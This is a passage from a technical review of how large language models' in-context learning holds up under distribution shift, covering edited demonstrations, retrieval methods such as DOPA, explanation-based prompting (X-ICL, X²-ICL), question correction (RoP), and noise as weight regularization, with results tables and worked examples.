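Edited demonstrations usually did more harm than irrelevant sentences, so confusion in the prompt doesn't explain all of the harm. An edited demonstration is nearly identical to an ordinary sentence but has the opposite label. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, study the same problem in a simplified mathematical setting, where the context contains correct examples that resemble the query but have the opposite label. Qiu and colleagues also tested edited sentences that were less similar in form to the originals. These did less harm than the closer edits when only a small share of the demonstrations was edited.

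The sentiment test is small and easy. The zero-shot scores are consistent with a test set of about 110 sentences, and most models labelled nearly all of them correctly. The experiment shows that correct demonstrations can lower accuracy substantially, but it is weak evidence of how much they lower it on ordinary reviews.

### Edited demonstrations for edited inputs

Qiu and colleagues also edited the test sentences in the same way as the demonstrations. This shows what happens when a user writes ordinary demonstrations and the inputs differ from them, and whether matching demonstrations would help. The table gives accuracy averaged over all 15 models.

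| Demonstrations | Unedited test sentences | Edited test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 77.8% |
| 32 unedited | 99.7% | 60.5% |
| 24 unedited, 8 edited | 99.4% | 71.7% |
| 16 unedited, 16 edited | 98.9% | 73.0% |
| 8 unedited, 24 edited | 96.7% | 74.9% |
| 32 edited | 90.6% | 79.0% |

On the edited sentences, unedited demonstrations lowered average accuracy by 17.3 points compared with the instruction alone. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 15 models, including some large ones. Qwen2.5-32B dropped from 79.1% to 37.3%. On a task with two labels, a score that far below 50% means the model was systematically choosing the wrong label. The unedited demonstrations probably led it to rely on words such as "wonderful" and overlook the negation.

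Matching demonstrations repaired this damage, but average accuracy was only 1.2 points higher than with no demonstrations. Nine models did better with 32 edited demonstrations than with the instruction alone, and six did worse. Qwen2.5-32B reached 99.2%. Two of the smallest models, Gemma-4 2B and Qwen3.5 2B, got steadily or almost steadily worse as the share of edited demonstrations rose, and ended far below chance at 28.8% and 15.8%.

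Mixing edited and unedited demonstrations looks like the best compromise for a user who expects some inputs to be perturbed and wants to keep the demonstrations. Editing 8 of the 32 demonstrations raised average accuracy on edited sentences by 11.2 points and lowered no model's accuracy on unedited sentences by more than 1.5 points. But the average on edited sentences was still 6 points below the zero-shot score.

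### Contextual evidence shift

Qiu and colleagues call their explanation "contextual evidence shift". Let P₀ be the distribution of unedited examples and P₁ the distribution of edited ones, each with correct labels, and let ρ be the share of demonstrations that are edited. The demonstrations as a whole then come from the mixture

P_ρ = (1 − ρ) · P₀ + ρ · P₁

From this mixture, the model forms an implicit hypothesis h, which covers the task and also what the inputs look like, which words matter and what to ignore. Its prediction for a query x averages over the possible hypotheses:

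p(y | x, D) ≈ ∫ p(y | x, h) · q(h | D) dh

Here D is the set of demonstrations, and q(h | D) is the weight the model gives to hypothesis h after reading them. Editing the demonstrations changes these weights but not the task. After reading many demonstrations that contain "can't say", the model may give too much weight to the hypothesis that opinions in this task are usually reversed, and then apply it to a sentence with no negation.

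A model need not treat all demonstrations equally. Suppose it gives demonstration i a weight wᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1. The effective share of edited evidence is then

m = Σ wᵢ, summed over the edited demonstrations

Let m be the share of a model's weight that falls on edited demonstrations. If 28 of 32 demonstrations are edited and the model weights them all equally, m is 28/32, or 0.875. If it gives each of the four unedited demonstrations seven times the weight of an edited one, m falls to 0.5. Differences in m could explain why the same prompt sharply lowers one model's accuracy and barely affects another's. Qiu and colleagues compared attention in a smaller and a larger model when only the first four demonstrations were unedited. Both models attended strongly to the demonstrations nearest the query, but the larger one attended more to the four unedited ones.

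Qiu and colleagues define the usefulness of a demonstration as the model's error rate without it minus its error rate with it. A correct demonstration can have positive usefulness for one kind of query and negative usefulness for another. The results on edited sentences support this for most models, but the account does not explain why two small models got worse when the demonstrations matched the test. It also does not predict how large a drop will be, because nobody has measured the weights wᵢ independently. Qiu and colleagues present it as an abstraction, not a full account of the mechanism.

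### Distracting details in logic and arithmetic

Two further experiments added distractions to the demonstrations without changing their answers. In ProverQA's logic problems, the model reads some facts and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. Each prompt had eight demonstrations with written reasoning. The edits added irrelevant facts, such as "Bob is a famous musician" in a problem about Alice, and shuffled the premises. The table gives average accuracy for 12 models on unedited problems.

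| Difficulty | No demonstrations | 8 unedited | 8 edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86.0% | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| Medium | 75.1% | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| Hard | 61.9% | 69.7% | 67.0% |

Edited demonstrations were slightly worse than unedited ones on the harder problems, but on average they were still 5 to 6 points better than no demonstrations. This is probably because the edits didn't change the reasoning and the answer format, the parts a model can imitate.

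Qiu and colleagues describe the effect of demonstrations on logic as strongly dependent on model size, but the model's generation seems to matter at least as much. On the hard problems, Llama-3.1-70B lost almost as much accuracy as Llama-3.1-8B (5.3 points against 5.9), while no Gemma-4 or Qwen3.5 model of any size lost more than 1.8 points.

The arithmetic experiment used 16 demonstrations and added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a problem that asks how many there are. On complex problems, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2% when all the demonstrations contained irrelevant numbers, while the 13B and 70B versions did not get worse. On simple problems, accuracy fell by 9.4 points for the 7B model and 6.4 points for the 70B model, and rose by 1.5 points for the 13B model.

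### The position of the demonstrations

In the sentiment task, Qiu and colleagues also varied the position of the edited demonstrations in the prompt. The table shows percent accuracy on unedited sentences when 28 of the 32 demonstrations were edited.

| Model | Random positions | First 28 | Middle 28 | Last 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72.9 | 70.1 | 61.0 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.6 | 85.2 | 91.8 | 92.8 |
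| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 | 93.6 | 98.2 | 98.9 |

The best order of demonstrations differed among the three small models. Llama-2-7B did worst when the edited demonstrations came last, which fits the paper's conclusion that smaller models are especially sensitive to the demonstrations nearest the query. The other two did best with that order. Position can therefore matter for a small model, but a user could not have predicted the best order. For Llama-3.1-70B, no order changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

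### A skewed mix of labels

Demonstrations also affect how common a model expects each label to be. Suppose that 28 of 32 demonstrations are positive, and that the model takes 7 to 1 as the starting odds for every new input. The wording of a negative tweet might favour "negative" by 3 to 1. The combined odds are then 7 to 3 for "positive", so the model gives the wrong label a probability of 70%. The harm comes from the mismatch between the label mix in the prompt and the mix in the test. If positive texts really are seven times as common in use, the same starting odds improve accuracy.

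*How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?* (2023) measured how skewed label frequencies in the prompt affect open models on text-classification tasks. The amount of skew a model could tolerate varied widely between models and tasks, and some models were about 90% robust. Larger model size and more detailed instructions both improved robustness. Detailed instructions probably help because they give the model information about the labels that doesn't depend on how often each label appears in the prompt.

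### Demonstrations of an unfamiliar rule

So far, adding demonstrations from the wrong source has mostly done harm. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, found the opposite on formal tasks, where accuracy kept rising up to 50 or 100 demonstrations. The nine tasks included:

- PARITY, in which the model decides whether a string such as 1001 has an even number of zeros
- finding the pattern "abcabb" in a longer string
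- checking whether one string is another in reverse
- checking a route through a maze
- calculating the balance left in a vending machine after a series of payments and purchases

A random process generated the strings for each task, and de Wynter controlled its probabilities. The demonstrations came from one setting of these probabilities, P. The tests came from five settings, Q, at a growing distance from P:

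δ = max |P − Q|

Here δ is the largest difference between corresponding probabilities, and it took the values 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85. In many tasks, the strings also got longer as δ rose. The average input in the pattern task grew from 40 characters to 179. Deliberate errors in 5% of the labels capped accuracy at 95%.

De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE with up to 100 demonstrations. In straight-line fits to the results, average accuracy without an instruction rose by 8.3 points at each step from 2 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 demonstrations, or about 40 points in all. With an instruction, the total rise was about 26 points. Some of the improvement came from models learning the required answer format, since de Wynter counted unreadable answers as wrong. Excluding those answers reduced the average rise per step only from 5.4 to 4.7 points, so most of the improvement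 came from models giving more correct answers.

The shift had a much smaller effect. As δ rose from 0 to 0.85, the fitted accuracy fell by about 2 points with an ordinary instruction, by 5 to 6 points when the demonstrations included written reasoning, and by about 11 points for GPT-4o with such reasoning. Prompts with written reasoning were among the most sensitive to the shift, although they gave the best result on four of the nine tasks. De Wynter suggests that these prompts tie the model more closely to the strings it has seen.

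More demonstrations did not make every task solvable. The best average accuracy was 94% on the pattern task, 61% on reversal, and 16% on the vending-machine calculation. On PARITY it was 80%, while a small neural network trained on 2,000 examples scored 95%. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but is not robust.

Once a prompt had enough demonstrations, they mattered more than the instruction. When de Wynter replaced the instruction with random words, accuracy started very low but caught up as demonstrations were added. On PARITY, models reached 80% with 100 demonstrations, the same as with the original instruction. Rearranging the same demonstrations changed the results little, but drawing a new random set for every query lowered GPT-4o's average accuracy from 48% to 43%. Most of that loss came from prompts without a meaningful instruction.

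One of de Wynter's tests appears to contradict the findings on label mix. GPT-4o did as well with demonstrations of a single label as with demonstrations of both. Even without an instruction, it averaged 48% with one label and 47% with two. To reach that score by learning the task from the demonstrations, it would have to infer what separates two classes from examples of only one. The paper is also inconsistent about which label was kept, giving negative in the main text and positive in the appendix. The result is therefore weak evidence that a skewed mix is harmless.

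### Why adding demonstrations helps in one case and hurts in the other

The most likely explanation is that the models in the two studies needed the demonstrations for different things. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove that a model pretrained on a mixture of many hidden tasks can efficiently pick up one of them from demonstrations. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. Classifying English text by sentiment or topic is a task that appears many times in any LLM's training data. An instruction or a few demonstrations are enough to identify it, and the labels are usually words whose meanings the model has already learned.

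Further demonstrations then add little information about the task, but they continue to add evidence about the kind of text to expect. Suppose a model weighs two assumptions. On the narrow one, every text is like a product review, and a few opinion words settle the label. On the broad one, the texts could come from anywhere. Say the starting odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the broad assumption, and each product review in the prompt is 1.2 times as probable on the narrow one. After n reviews, the odds in favour of the narrow assumption are

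1.2ⁿ / 4

In this invented example, the narrow assumption has a probability of 34% after 4 demonstrations, 82% after 16 and 99% after 32. If the test input is a tweet or a sentence in dialect, every added review makes the model more confident in the wrong assumption. This would produce the decline that Hatanpää and colleagues observed. It would also explain why naming the source in the prompt works, since that gives the model the right assumption directly.

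In PARITY without an instruction, only the demonstrations show what the labels 0 and 1 mean. An unrelated rule would match each label about half the time, so 10 correct demonstrations rule out all but about one in 1,000 such rules. The correct rule is also correct at every value of δ. Each demonstration may still make the model expect strings that are too short or too regular, but this harm is small compared with the benefit of finding the rule.

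Experiments with small models trained only on mathematical functions fit this account. These models must infer an unknown function from the input-output pairs in the prompt, so they depend completely on these demonstrations. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reports that transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, could learn linear functions even when the demonstrations and the query came from different distributions. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz found in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning Under Distribution Shifts* that transformers handled mild shifts better than a simpler network did, but that both deteriorated under severe ones.

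Evidence also suggests that demonstrations rarely teach a model something entirely new. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained a GPT-2 model on some mathematical functions and gave it demonstrations of others. It performed poorly on the new functions because it selected from those it had learned in pretraining. De Wynter's tasks are well-known problems in computer science, so the LLMs may also have been selecting a familiar rule. They would still need many demonstrations to distinguish that rule from the alternatives when the strings consist of arbitrary symbols.

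Other differences between the two studies could have contributed. De Wynter mostly changed the probabilities and lengths of strings made from the same symbols, whereas a new domain or dialect brings in new words. The studies also used different models, and de Wynter urges caution in applying results from artificial data to natural language. A direct test would be to repeat a sentiment experiment with meaningless symbols as labels and no instruction. If the explanation is right, adding demonstrations from the wrong source should raise accuracy at first, because the model would need them to learn what the symbols mean.

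## Can choosing or explaining demonstrations better make them work under shift?

Choosing or explaining demonstrations better improves performance under shift, but usually by only a few points. Most studies compare sets of demonstrations with each other and not with a zero-shot prompt, so they cannot show whether a user should include demonstrations at all. Correcting the input before the model answers has produced larger gains against typos and distracting details, mainly in older models.

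### Retrieving similar demonstrations

A user with a large pool of labelled examples can choose different demonstrations for every input. In the simplest method that Schoch and Ji (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, describe, an embedding model turns the input and every example in the pool into vectors. A program then picks the examples whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the input's:

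sim(q, x) = ⟨q, x⟩ / (‖q‖ · ‖x‖)

Here q is the vector of the input and x is the vector of a candidate. Other methods train the retriever on feedback from an LLM or penalise candidates that resemble demonstrations already chosen. According to the survey, neither similarity nor diversity is the better criterion on every dataset.

The most similar example is not always the most useful, even without a shift. In *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, Song, Li and Xu (2026) used a decision model, which gives a probability for each of several options, to estimate how likely each of the 20 nearest examples was to help with the input. Choosing the eight with the highest estimates instead of the eight nearest raised average accuracy on five standard datasets by 3.3 to 6.3 points for two small LLMs. The demonstrations came from the same datasets as the test inputs, so these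 gains are in-distribution.

When the input comes from a new source, the demonstration pool may contain nothing close to it in both subject and style. Xu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust In-Context Learning*, give the example of the film review "A sour , nasty offering". From a pool of Amazon reviews, nearest-neighbour retrieval returned a long complaint about canned fruit that tasted off. The complaint is related to sourness in the literal sense, but it doesn't match the film review in length or tone.

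### DOPA and the unseen source

Xu and colleagues' own method, DOPA, tries to find examples in the pool that resemble the new source when the current input is the only data available from that source. It has four steps.

1. The developer fine-tunes an LLM on the source data and keeps an unmodified copy. The fine-tuned model represents the source, and the unmodified one stands in for the unseen target.
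2. A program scores every source example x by the difference in log perplexity between the two models, S(x) = log PPL_target(x) − log PPL_source(x), and keeps the 800 with the lowest scores.
3. It ranks these 800 by similarity to the test input and starts with the most similar ones.
4. It goes down the ranking and adds an example only if the average distance between the chosen demonstrations does not fall. It stops at three demonstrations per label.

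Suppose one review has a perplexity of 30 under the unmodified model and 20 under the fine-tuned one, so its score is ln(30/20) = 0.41. Another has perplexities of 24 and 22, so its score is 0.09. Fine-tuning on the source made the second review only slightly more probable, so DOPA treats it as less typical of the source and gives it preference.

The distance in step 4 is the Mahalanobis distance,

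d(xᵢ, xⱼ) = √((hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (hᵢ − hⱼ))

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the embeddings of the two examples and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. It measures each difference relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction. If one feature has a variance of 4 and an unrelated one has a variance of 0.25, a difference of 1 counts as 0.5 in the first and as 2 in the second. The constraint therefore keeps out near-duplicates, which ranking by similarity alone tends to produce.

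Xu and colleagues tested DOPA on BOSS, using demonstrations from each task's in-distribution dataset. The table averages their results over six open models of up to 8 billion parameters. The trained retriever is DrICL, which learns from an LLM's feedback. The named-entity scores cover only legal text and social media.

| Task | Random | Nearest neighbours | Trained retriever | DOPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
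| Sentiment | 58.5 | 57.7 | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| Toxicity | 57.7 | 55.7 | 58.8 | 60.0 |
| NLI | 37.3 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 39.1 |
| Named entities | 35.4 | 45.7 | 37.0 | 47.0 |

On the three classification tasks, nearest-neighbour retrieval did worse than random choice in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. DOPA beat random choice in all 18, by about 2 points on average. The NLI scores are all close to 33%, the score expected from guessing among three labels, so they are weak evidence about how to choose demonstrations for a model that can do the task.

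Named entities are the exception, with nearest-neighbour retrieval raising the average by 10 points over random choice and DOPA adding another 1.3. This fits the earlier BOSS results, where demonstrations also helped most on this task. The gain varied by model, however. DOPA beat random choice by only 0.7 points with Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the six models on this task, but by 10.8 points with the closed model GPT-4o-mini.

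Xu and colleagues report no zero-shot scores. With DOPA's demonstrations, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 69.9% on sentiment, 69.1% on toxicity and 36.5% on NLI. Yuan and colleagues reported zero-shot scores of 73.3%, 68.7% and 48.9% for the same model. Xu and colleagues drew smaller samples with a more even mix of labels, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they are no evidence that DOPA beats a plain instruction on classification.

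The stand-in also has a weakness, because the score S(x) does not depend on the target. Step 2 therefore keeps the same 800 Amazon reviews whether the test inputs are tweets or film reviews. These are the least typical Amazon reviews, but they may not be similar to tweets. Only the similarity ranking uses the test input. Removing it lowered Llama 3.2 3B's average over the four tasks by 2.6 points, more than removing the stand-in (1.7) or the diversity constraint (1.6).

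The choice of stand-in also affects the score. On sentiment, Llama 3.2 3B scored 59.3% with itself as the stand-in, 56.7% with Qwen3-1.7B, and 56.0% with random demonstrations.

Xu and colleagues offer a proof that the stand-in's error at every text is at most ε/m for each of the two models. ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, and m is the lowest probability that either distribution gives to any text. The proof doesn't account for negative terms in this divergence, which can cancel positive ones. If the true probabilities of two texts are 0.5 and 0.5 and the model's are 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.020 and the claimed limit is 0.051, but the error for the first text is ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. The case for DOPA therefore rests on its test scores.

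### Retrieval with perturbed text

Retrieval has a different effect when the shift is a perturbation. In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) attacked test inputs, demonstrations and the retrieval pool in turn, mostly with LLaMA-2-7B and eight demonstrations. They measured the attack success rate, the share of clean accuracy that a model loses under attack.

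Retrieving demonstrations instead of choosing them at random lowered the success rate of attacks that edited the test inputs by 4.87%. On SST-2, for example, typos cut accuracy from 92.7% to 58.1% with random demonstrations and from 95.2% to 63.8% with an embedding-based retriever. Retrieval was therefore 5.7 points more accurate under attack, but it was already 2.5 points more accurate on clean text.

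Attacks on the demonstrations themselves succeeded 2% more often with retrieval. Yu and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in the demonstrations. A model may well rely more on examples that closely resemble the input, so errors in those examples would do more harm.

They also replaced half of the pool with text from other sources and describe the effect as negligible. On SST-2, the drop in accuracy was small with random demonstrations (1.6 points) but larger with the embedding-based retriever (5.8 points). On the inference dataset RTE, accuracy fell by 8.1 and 11.2 points, respectively. A retriever evidently does not always filter out unsuitable examples.

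As a defence, Yu and colleagues proposed DARD, which adds attacked examples to the retrieval pool. It works like data augmentation but without training the model, since an input with typos can now retrieve demonstrations with typos. They report that DARD reduced the attack success rate by 15% compared with the baselines. Like augmentation, though, it requires someone to produce examples of the attack in advance.

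### Prompts with very many demonstrations

Newer LLMs can take hundreds of demonstrations in a prompt, which makes selecting them less important and labelling them more expensive. *MAPLE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the labelling cost by including examples that an LLM labelled. *Many-Shot Scaling of In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Demonstrations* reports that demonstrations with the model's own labels did better than ones with correct labels, whether the prompt had few or many. Performance also improved consistently with more self-labelled demonstrations.

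A user facing a shift could apply the same idea to unlabelled text from the new source to get matching demonstrations without paying annotators. On BOSS, however, matching demonstrations helped mainly in question answering, so the gain on other tasks would probably be small. Filling a long prompt with examples from the wrong source looks riskier, because Hatanpää and colleagues found that the harm grew with the number of demonstrations.

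### Demonstrations with written reasons

An ordinary demonstration gives only an answer, and a model can often reproduce the answers by following a shortcut such as word overlap. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore add a reason to each demonstration. People write a few reasons, and an LLM uses them as examples to write the rest. At test time, the LLM writes its own reason before it chooses a label.

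He et al. call the method X-ICL. They report that it improved on baselines by over 6% on eight adversarial test sets with five LLMs, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Methods that select better demonstrations had worked well in-distribution, but they were 8% less accurate than X-ICL on these sets.

*Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) extended the method to X²-ICL, in which each demonstration contains a reason for every possible label, including the wrong ones. In an invented NLI example, the premise is "A man is waiting at a bus stop" and the hypothesis is "The man is going to work." The model first writes the strongest reason it can for each of entailment, neutral and contradiction. It then chooses the label with the most valid reason, which is neutral here because people also take buses to other places.

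Formally, X-ICL predicts a label from the input x and one reason, while X²-ICL uses a reason for each of the L labels:

ŷ = argmax over y of p(y | r₁, …, r_L, x)

Honda and Oka gave each model eight demonstrations and used GPT-4o to write the reasons. Seven of their shifted test sets were for NLI, including HANS and the three rounds of ANLI. The eighth, PAWS, tests whether a model can tell if two sentences that share most of their words have the same meaning. The table shows percent accuracy, and its first three columns are averages over the seven NLI sets.

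| Model | NLI, no reasons | X-ICL | X²-ICL | PAWS, no reasons | X-ICL | X²-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.7 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.2 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 58.1 | 56.3 | 66.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.4 | 73.3 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 60.4 | 63.5 | 64.9 | 48.6 | 46.6 | 42.0 |

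X²-ICL raised NLI accuracy by 1.5 to 6.4 points over demonstrations without explanations. X-ICL raised it about half as much and slightly lowered accuracy on PAWS for every model. For ANLI, the shift is smaller than it looks because the demonstrations came from ANLI's first round, though Honda and Oka point out that the rounds had different annotators.

Both methods reduce accuracy on familiar data. On SNLI, which supplied the demonstrations for the other NLI sets, X²-ICL lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89.8% to 82.7%. On QQP, the source of the paraphrase demonstrations, Phi-4 fell from 81.1% to 70.8%. A user who doesn't know whether the next input will be shifted may therefore lose as much accuracy as they gain. X²-ICL also requires a fixed, fairly short list of labels and makes the model write more text for every input.

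Honda and Oka compared GPT-4o's outputs under X-ICL and X²-ICL to see where the gains came from. With X-ICL, the model often answered "neutral" because the premise did not state the hypothesis outright. With X²-ICL, it was more willing to draw inferences. For example, it concluded that someone with an equation named after them was probably influential. This willingness also caused some errors, as when the model used outside knowledge about a film director, which the task did not allow.

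Much of the benefit came from reasoning before answering. On ANLI, GPT-4o averaged 64.4% with plain demonstrations and 70.9% with X²-ICL. Adding an instruction to think step by step after the plain demonstrations raised accuracy to 68.8%, slightly above X-ICL's 68.2%. About 4.4 points of X²-ICL's 6.5-point gain therefore required no written reasons in the demonstrations. Accuracy did not improve further when the instruction also asked for the case for each label, because GPT-4o often did not follow that part. The remaining 2 points seem to depend on demonstrating the format.

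This has an awkward implication for models trained to reason, which already work through a problem before they answer. The only one in the study, DeepSeek-R1 8B, gained 4.5 points on NLI from X²-ICL but lost 6.6 on PAWS, where it fell well below the 50% expected from guessing. It is small and scored only 59.6% on SNLI with plain demonstrations, so it is a poor guide to larger reasoning models. Honda and Oka's main comparisons also leave out a prompt with no demonstrations, so they don't show whether a strong model needs the eight examples at all.

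Retrieval and explanation had different weaknesses. Honda and Oka tested Set-BSR, a retriever that selects demonstrations covering different aspects of the input. Set-BSR raised GPT-4o's average on the seven NLI sets by only 0.3 points, but it raised accuracy on PAWS by 7.1 points, slightly more than X²-ICL did. Set-BSR chose from up to 44,000 labelled examples, whereas X²-ICL needed eight demonstrations and one explained example per label. Neither method used labelled data from the shifted test sets.

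### Correcting the question and guiding the answer

A developer can change a perturbed input to suit the model instead of changing the demonstrations. *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of the same name (RoP) that changes the question in this way, much as self-denoising changes the instruction.

1. An LLM edits some training questions, for example by scrambling letters or adding irrelevant details.
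2. From pairs of edited and original questions, a prompt-writing program called APE produces an instruction for undoing the edits. An LLM follows this instruction to correct each test question.
3. From corrected questions and their answers, APE produces a second instruction, which guides the model in solving the problem. The final prompt contains this instruction, some corrected examples and the corrected test question.

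Mu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on six sets of arithmetic problems with five kinds of edit. The plain prompt contained only the question, while other prompts included examples of step-by-step reasoning. With the plain prompt, the model answered 84.3% of the unedited questions correctly.

| Edit to the question | Plain prompt | Examples of reasoning | RoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or changed letters | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
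| Lookalike characters | 76.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Reordered words | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| Words that sound the same | 72.2 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Irrelevant details | 58.9 | 58.4 | 74.0 |

RoP beat the plain zero-shot prompt on every kind of edit, by 1.8 to 15.1 points. It gained less than 3 points over examples of reasoning, except on irrelevant details, where those examples did not help at all. Part of RoP's advantage may be unrelated to robustness, because its guidance could also help on unedited questions, and Mu and colleagues tested only the plain prompt on those.

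Most of the benefit came from correcting the question. On three of the datasets with scrambled letters, correction alone raised average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.5%, and guidance added another 0.9 points. Guidance without correction did not help. Asking the model to correct the question and solve it in one step lowered accuracy to 68.7%, so the two tasks seem to interfere with each other.

An ordinary spell-checker worked less well than RoP. On simple algebra problems from SingleEq with scrambled letters, the spell-checker lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4%, while RoP raised it to 95.3%. The spell-checker corrects each word without using its context and can replace a misspelt word with the wrong one.

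RoP can also remove or distort useful information. On commonsense questions with irrelevant details, GPT-3.5 scored 74.8% with the plain prompt and 70.8% with RoP. The method used 1.7 to 3 times as many tokens per question as the plain prompt. It needs no labelled data from the target, but it needs examples of the expected edits. GPT-4o produced the edits for both the correction examples and the test, so the results do not show how well RoP handles unanticipated errors. The results also do not cover text from a new source.

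The gains were much smaller in newer models. The table gives accuracy on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, averaged over the five kinds of edit. OpenAI trained o1-mini and o3-mini to reason before answering.

| Model | Unedited, plain prompt | Edited, plain prompt | Edited, RoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.0 | 56.6 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 75.5 | 79.0 |
| o1-mini | 83.5 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
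| o3-mini | 85.4 | 83.1 | 85.4 |

The edits lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 17 points but lowered that of the two reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, by only 1 to 2, so RoP had little lost accuracy to recover. RoP raised accuracy by 1.4 points for o1-mini and 2.3 for o3-mini on a test of 254 questions, where each question counts for 0.4 points. When the edits used lookalike characters, RoP lowered o1-mini's accuracy from 87.8% to 85.4%.

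Guidance without correction sometimes lowered these models' accuracy far more than the edits had. With only an instruction from APE, o1-mini's accuracy on questions with sound-alike words fell from 82.3% to 42.5%, and o3-mini's accuracy on questions with irrelevant details fell from 80.7% to 50.8%.

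## Why are the gains small and narrow?

The gains are narrow because each remedy supplies little information about the new data. Edited training examples give a model evidence only about the features that the edits change, and demonstrations mostly help an LLM choose among functions it learned in pretraining. The gains are small partly because out-of-distribution accuracy tends to follow in-distribution accuracy, and fine-tuned models seldom have much room to improve in-distribution. Researchers have proved parts of this account for linear models and small transformers, but the evidence from LLMs is thinner.

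### Noise as a penalty on weights

The effect of random edits is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each feature xⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adds up the results. Suppose a developer adds random noise εⱼ to every feature in a set S and keeps the correct answer y. The noise has mean zero and variance σ², and it is independent of the data and of the noise on other features. The expected squared loss is then

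E[(y − w·(x + ε))²] = E[(y − w·x)²] − 2·E[(y − w·x)(w·ε)] + E[(w·ε)²]

The middle term is zero because the noise averages zero for every example. The last term is σ² times the sum of the squared weights in S, so

loss with noise = clean loss + σ² · Σ wⱼ², summed over S

Adding random noise with variance σ² to a set S of features acts as a penalty of σ² times the sum of the squared weights on those features. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) points out that the match is exact for linear regression. When S contains every feature, the result is ridge regression, a standard method for keeping weights small. If the developer adds noise to only a share λ of the examples, the penalty shrinks to λσ² times the same sum. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived a more general version for neural networks.

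The penalty applies only to features in S. If a feature outside S is correlated with a noised one, the model can recover some accuracy by giving it more weight. In an invented example, two features of a review predict its rating y: x₁ measures the opinion words and x₂ the topic. All three variables have mean 0 and variance 1. Each feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the rating, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. With noise of variance σ₁² on the first feature and σ₂² on the second, the best weights solve

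(1 + σ₁²) · w₁ + 0.5 · w₂ = 0.6

0.5 · w₁ + (1 + σ₂²) · w₂ = 0.6

Without noise, both weights are 0.4. With noise of variance 0.75 on the opinion words alone, w₁ falls to 0.2 and w₂ rises to 0.5. The table gives the mean squared error of these two models and a third, trained with the same noise on the opinion words in half of the examples and on the topic in the other half.

| | No noise in training | Noise on opinion words | Noise on each in half the examples |
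|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (opinion words, topic) | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.32 |
| Error on clean data | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Error with noisy opinion words | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Error with a noisy topic | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Error when the topic cue reverses | 1.16 | 1.55 | 1.10 |

Adding noise to the opinion words in training protects the model against the same noise at test time but makes it more vulnerable to any change in the topic. In the last row, the extreme case, topics that went with good ratings in training go with bad ones in the test. Always predicting the average rating would give an error of 1.00, so relying on the topic is then worse than ignoring the text. The mixture does better than plain training on all three shifts, though its error on clean data is 0.02 higher. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in table-based inference, where training on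 one type of edit often lowered accuracy on others and a mixture worked better.

### Edits that cover only some spurious features

Some edits remove all the information in a feature, for example by replacing it with a random value. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses what happens when such edits cover only some of the spurious features. In its model, one core feature and several spurious features each point to one of two equally common labels, and the features are independent given the label. The edits randomise the chosen spurious features in every training example and leave the core feature unchanged.

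With unlimited data, logistic regression gives the edited features a weight of zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. Whether the model classifies an input correctly then depends on a simple sum:

score = core strength + strengths of unedited features that point to the correct label − strengths of unedited features that point to the wrong one

The prediction is correct if the score is positive. A feature's strength is the log-odds that it agrees with the label in training. In the invented example below, the core feature has a strength of 2 (it agrees with the label 88% of the time) and two spurious features each have a strength of 3 (95%).

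| Features that mislead | No edits | Edits to the first feature | Edits to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| First only | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Second only | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Both | −4 | −1 | 2 |

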